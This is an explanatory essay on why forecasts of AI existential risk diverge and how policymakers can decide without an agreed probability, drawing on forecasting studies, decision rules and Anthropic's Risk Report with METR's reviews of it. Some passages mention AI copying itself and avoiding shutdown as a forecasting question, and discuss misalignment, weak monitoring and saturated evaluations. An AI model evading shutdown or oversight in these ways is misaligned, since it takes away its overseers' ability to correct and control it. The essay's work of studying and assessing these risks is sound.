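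*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's attempt in 2023 to find out why people disagree. It put 11 "skeptical" people, mostly superforecasters, together with 11 "concerned" experts for eight weeks. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%).

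The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happens to less intelligent species. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together, such as whether evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

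The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included extinction and other severe harms, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. So much of the disagreement was about when things would go wrong and how badly.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar divide among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Learning about the research may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read it.

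### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

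This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low extinction figure only a little less. The four results all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Faster progress also makes catastrophe more likely only if progress is dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their view of long-term risk. A group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, which supports averaging forecasts, at least for short-run questions.

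Newer surveys mostly show how much the estimates depend on the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but "catastrophe" included financial losses of over $100 billion, a much lower threshold than extinction. AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reports medians of 5% or 10%, depending on which of three wordings was used to ask about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject averaged about 50% on a similar question, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a typical group.

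The institute's expert panel answered a more precise question in May and June 2026, which it reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered once for slow AI progress, where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and once for rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their medians were:

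| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are still judgements, but they are more useful than a single p(doom) because a reader can see how much of the risk depends on the speed of progress.

### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among human researchers, the middle 90% lay between 0% and 70%.

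The 241 models aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be. They learned from many of the same texts, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* models is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the average of 241 models is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

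Kauk also thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. But more expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and Kauk considers whether more capable models might have some information about their own abilities. Training models on texts without any published estimates could test this. Until someone does that, the 10% mostly repeats what people have written, and anyone who has already counted the human surveys shouldn't count it as further evidence.

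### Can anyone detect an exaggerated risk?

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments against relying on judgement is that even a long track record couldn't expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. People measure track records with scoring rules, formulas that grade probability forecasts against what happened. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

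One calculation uses two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports that probability. G does the same, except that it never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result is that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F gets the better score.

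But F and G forecast different events in that example, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out. They get the same score on every event with a true probability above 1%, so only rarer events can distinguish them. The rough calculation below estimates how many rarer events that takes with the logarithmic score.

1. For an event with true probability *p* below 1%, F's expected lead over G is *p* ln(*p*/0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.99).
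2. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1%, the lead is about 0.0025 per event. Its standard deviation is about 0.05, because F usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot.
3. Over *n* events, the average lead has a standard deviation of 0.05/√*n*. F is ahead with 95% probability when 0.0025 is about 1.645 times this, so √*n* is about 33 and *n* is roughly 1,000.

Only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, so testing F and G takes about 100,000 forecasts in all, not a hundred million. Using the Brier score takes about as many. Testing F and G only on unlikely events would take about 1,000.

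It is possible to catch people who exaggerate rare risks, but we don't have a thousand events comparable to extinction by AI. Forecasts of bank failures and earthquakes could show that someone handles small probabilities well, but this skill may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument, which is much better than the one about scoring, with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year.

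They also suggest that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning a probability of 0 to something that happens, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But they explain in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, which contradicts this conclusion. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The mean is about 3.4%, and reporting 10% would lower their expected score. Reporting the mean isn't exaggeration, even though it is far above the middle value of 0.1%, because the event will happen about 3.4% of the time if the forecaster is right about the three possibilities.

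### What a usable estimate states

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for one-off events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with his defence. In an older post, Alexander argued that even a made-up number can improve a decision. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten people and less than a trillion, and their guess will reflect some of that knowledge. titotal replies that common sense limits how wrong a guess about a population can be, but a guess about extinction could be wrong by a factor of a million without anyone noticing.

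Hickman defends numerical probabilities by arguing that words are worse. People understand "unlikely" in very different ways, and numbers also let people work out what would change someone's mind. Hickman compares a person who gives doom a probability of one in a million with one who gives it 10%. Suppose the first thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the first person's p(doom) can rise by a factor of at most 100 under Bayes' rule, and the second's by at most 1.25. (Hickman has the first person's rising a thousandfold, which isn't possible with these numbers.) Both people can tell each other before the attack how much it would change their p(doom).

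To be usable, an estimate of AI risk needs to state the event it covers, the date and the conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes two estimates from AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is more extreme but easier to use because it has a date and conditions. To judge it, a reader would also need to know how Williams arrived at it, what range of figures Williams would find reasonable, and what evidence would change it.

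In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo notes that some people report what their model of AI implies, while others first adjust for the chance that they have missed something. As a result, when someone says "90%", listeners argue about whether anybody could be that sure about the future instead of discussing the reasons for the estimate. Ngo suggests making claims about the model, such as "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive", and saying separately how much one trusts the model.

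Suppose two people agree that a model gives a 90% chance of doom, and both would say 5% without it. One gives the model a 50% chance of being right and arrives at 47.5%. The other gives it 10% and arrives at 13.5%. They agree about the argument and disagree only about how far to trust it, which is Knight's second estimate. As a reader of Ngo's post pointed out, doubting the model lowers the answer only because the fallback estimate, here 5%, is low. Someone whose fallback is also 90% should say 90% however little they trust the model.

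## How to decide when no probability is agreed

Even after people have explained how they reached their estimates, some will still put the risk at 0.1% and others at 20%. Governments can't wait for them to agree, because carrying on as before is also a decision. Some people give no number, but they still disagree about what to do.

### What follows from not knowing

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. His response is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for doom because it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it will all hang together, so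 people who keep arguing talk themselves into pessimism.

One objection is that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land. Cowen answers that Americans have had decades of physical safety without radical technological change, but that this period is ending anyway. If the future is radically uncertain whatever we do, he argues, we should pursue the benefits of AI, which could be immense and include help with other existential risks. Cowen also feared that waiting would let China take the lead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it.

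Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or religious converts, but this wouldn't make the chance that they kill us 1%, because the items aren't equally likely and anyone can make the list longer. A lack of evidence isn't reassuring either. Alexander recalls doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

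Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. Cowen says nobody can foresee the future, but he also calls extinction a "distant possibility", which implies a low probability without giving a number. Alexander's claim that a totally uncertain person should assign 50% has a similar problem, because the figure depends on how one counts the possibilities. He doesn't rely on this rule for AI, though. His own estimate was 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

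Alexander doesn't answer Cowen's best argument, which is that stopping AI also has unknown consequences. This is a good reason to demand a defence of stopping as well as of going ahead, but it doesn't show that going ahead is the better gamble. Cowen's case for that relies on his view that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make. The history of technology is a biased guide, since nobody would be left to look back on an invention that had killed everyone. There are also options between stopping and going ahead, such as going ahead with more safeguards.

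Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Cowen on policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They prefer policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to respond better to new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would deprive their users of something valuable because of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about governments using unreliable probabilities in cost-benefit calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could justify stopping AI development. If we also count everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability would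 be enough. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions are likely to *increase* existential risk, and it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high.

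The argument about freedom doesn't depend on the claim that restrictions increase risk, since a government can presume in favour of liberty without believing that liberty is safe. However, if AI developers are free to risk everyone's lives, the people who never agreed to that risk also have a claim to protection.

### One safeguard, three rules

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a safeguard that costs 1 unit would halve its probability. If that probability is *p* without the safeguard, the expected cost is 1,000*p* without it and 1 + 500*p* with it. Under a rule of minimizing expected cost, the safeguard is therefore worth buying if *p* is above 0.2%.

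People who use expected value need to agree only on whether *p* is above or below 0.2%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%, so both would buy the safeguard, while a skeptic who put it at 0.12% would not.

The threshold also depends on values, so two people who agree on the probability can still disagree about the safeguard. Someone who counts future generations might put the loss from the catastrophe at 1,000,000 units, which lowers the threshold to 0.0002%, far below the skeptic's 0.12%.

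Now suppose a committee can't agree on a probability but accepts a range from 0.01% to 12%.

| Option | Expected cost if *p* is 0.01% | Expected cost if *p* is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.1 | 120 |
| Safeguard | 1.05 | 61 |

If the committee follows the maxmin rule, it buys the safeguard because the worst expected result is −61 with it and −120 without it.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule in 1986. A person leaves the status quo only if the change is better under every probability in the range. Buying the safeguard would waste money if the probability were 0.01%, so a committee without it won't buy it. But removing it would be a mistake if the probability were 12%, so a committee that already has it will keep it. Two committees with the same evidence and values can therefore have opposite policies only because one already had the safeguard.

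Bewley's rule has some appeal because it doesn't make anyone change course because of an arbitrary number. But it needs a status quo, and people can describe the status quo for AI in at least two ways. It could be that companies keep building more powerful systems, in which case a restriction needs justifying, or it could be a world without superhuman AI, in which case the companies need to justify building it. Cowen would say there is no status quo to keep.

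In this example, the maxmin decision depends only on whether the top of the probability range is above 0.2%. Under Bewley's rule, a committee without the safeguard buys it only if the bottom of the range is above 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter still. The safeguard loses 1 unit if the risk is negligible, so it fails their test however high the top of the range is. Only measures with other benefits, such as better protection against cyberattacks, would pass.

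The maxmin decision also depends on which dangers the committee considers. Suppose the safeguard could itself cause an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps by giving one government control of all advanced AI, and the committee thinks the probability of this could be as high as 15%. Adding the two risks gives a worst expected result of about −211 with the safeguard (1 for the safeguard, 60 for the original danger and 150 for the new one). This is worse than the −120 without it, so the committee rejects the safeguard. It would accept the safeguard if the highest probability of the new danger were below 5.9%.

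So people who don't name a probability still argue about the ends of the range, the default, and which dangers to include. Cowen, who fears a Chinese lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that restrictions increase the risk, each propose adding a danger to the list. Deciding whether to accept these additions takes judgement, as choosing *p* did.

### Sunstein on worst cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered a simpler rule for regulators in his 2020 article *Maximin*. Under maximin, a regulator picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule uses no probabilities, unlike maxmin expected utility, which uses a range of them.

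Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation, because regulators who follow it will give up large benefits to avoid very unlikely harms. But he allows that it may make sense under Knightian uncertainty if the worst outcome is catastrophic. Even then, he sees a problem if removing the danger would be very costly or would mean giving up very large gains. A new technology may also have an unknown chance of producing what he calls miracles, the opposite of worst cases, and many people expect both from AI.

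The main objection to maximin is that ignoring probabilities leads to bad decisions, as in the example of the invented safeguard. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 units without the safeguard and 1,001 with it, because the catastrophe can still happen. A regulator who follows maximin therefore rejects the safeguard, even though it halves the risk and adds a loss of only 1 unit. The same regulator would accept a loss of up to 1,000 units for a safeguard that removed the risk completely, even if the risk was one in a billion.

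Maximin also doesn't help when every option could end in catastrophe. For example, a ban on advanced AI might leave people without a treatment that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Sunstein's exception is therefore most useful when the precaution couldn't itself lead to catastrophe, and people disagree about whether restrictions on AI could.

### Reporting the evidence on each side

Someone who wants to avoid a single p(doom) could report how much evidence there is for and against a catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes this using two terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against it.

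Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If someone asked you for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

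If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the Belief that the man is guilty is 80%. The other 20% is the chance that the testimony is worthless, which isn't evidence that he is innocent.

Lohn writes an assessment of AI risk as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. Someone who says 25% and thinks they know everything relevant would write [0.25, 0.75, 0], so their Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Someone with almost no evidence either way could also say 25%, but their numbers might be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which assessment it came from.

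People who seem far apart may also agree on more than they realise. The skeptics and the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration started with medians of 0.1% and 25%. Lohn points out that they could in theory have had the same Belief, with the skeptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned experts at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked the two groups for their Beliefs, but the arguments they gave suggest that their Beliefs differed.

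These numbers aren't enough to make a decision, because the probability of catastrophe depends on how we treat ignorance. Lohn gets 25% from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] by leaving out the 0.996 for ignorance and dividing 0.001 by 0.004. If we instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, we get about 50%. There is hardly any evidence, so we can't use it to choose between the two methods.

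We could also leave the numbers unconverted and treat Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range, though Lohn warns that this isn't always valid after someone has combined conflicting evidence. A range from 0.1% to 99.7% includes the 0.2% threshold for the invented safeguard, so the decision still depends on a further rule. A maxmin chooser would buy the safeguard, while someone following Bewley's rule would stay with whatever was in place.

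Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's estimate represents ignorance, combining their evidence raises the Belief to 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If the rest represents evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on how one handles the conflict between the experts.

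Those methods assume that each expert brings separate evidence. Experts on AI have often read the same papers, so for them Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. For the two experts with no ignorance, it gives about 17%. Lohn admits that the wide variation in answers between methods is an important shortcoming, and that people have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief.

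Governments also can't use plausibility to decide which dangers deserve attention first, because it is close to 100% for any danger that nobody has studied. But Lohn sensibly advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would at least give them Keynes's weight of evidence, which a p(doom) leaves out.

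### A verdict in words

AI companies already make decisions using judgements that aren't single numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and states its main claims in words. The company considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment across its behaviour that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from such misalignment would be mitigated. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

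In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

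Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

This verdict is more informative than "low" alone. It separates the estimate from how much the reviewers trust the evidence, as Knight recommended. It also gives a reason, so readers can tell when the verdict will go out of date. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, a more capable model needs a new assessment even if nothing else has changed.

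Words are harder than numbers to compare with a threshold. Readers who have no numerical definitions may take "very unlikely" to mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean a 20% to 45% chance of failure. Multiplying these ranges gives a chance of unmitigated misalignment between 0.02% and 4.5%, which is too wide a range to decide on the hypothetical safeguard.

People can misread numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure was about a thousand times lower. A word with a range would be clearer than a word or a number alone.

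A company can also decide in advance what it will do if its models reach a certain level of ability, so that it doesn't have to agree on a probability later. Anthropic has an early warning threshold of this kind for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This is hard to tell partly because, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report. A threshold can replace an agreed probability only if people can measure whether a model has crossed it and the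 company doesn't move it whenever a model gets close.
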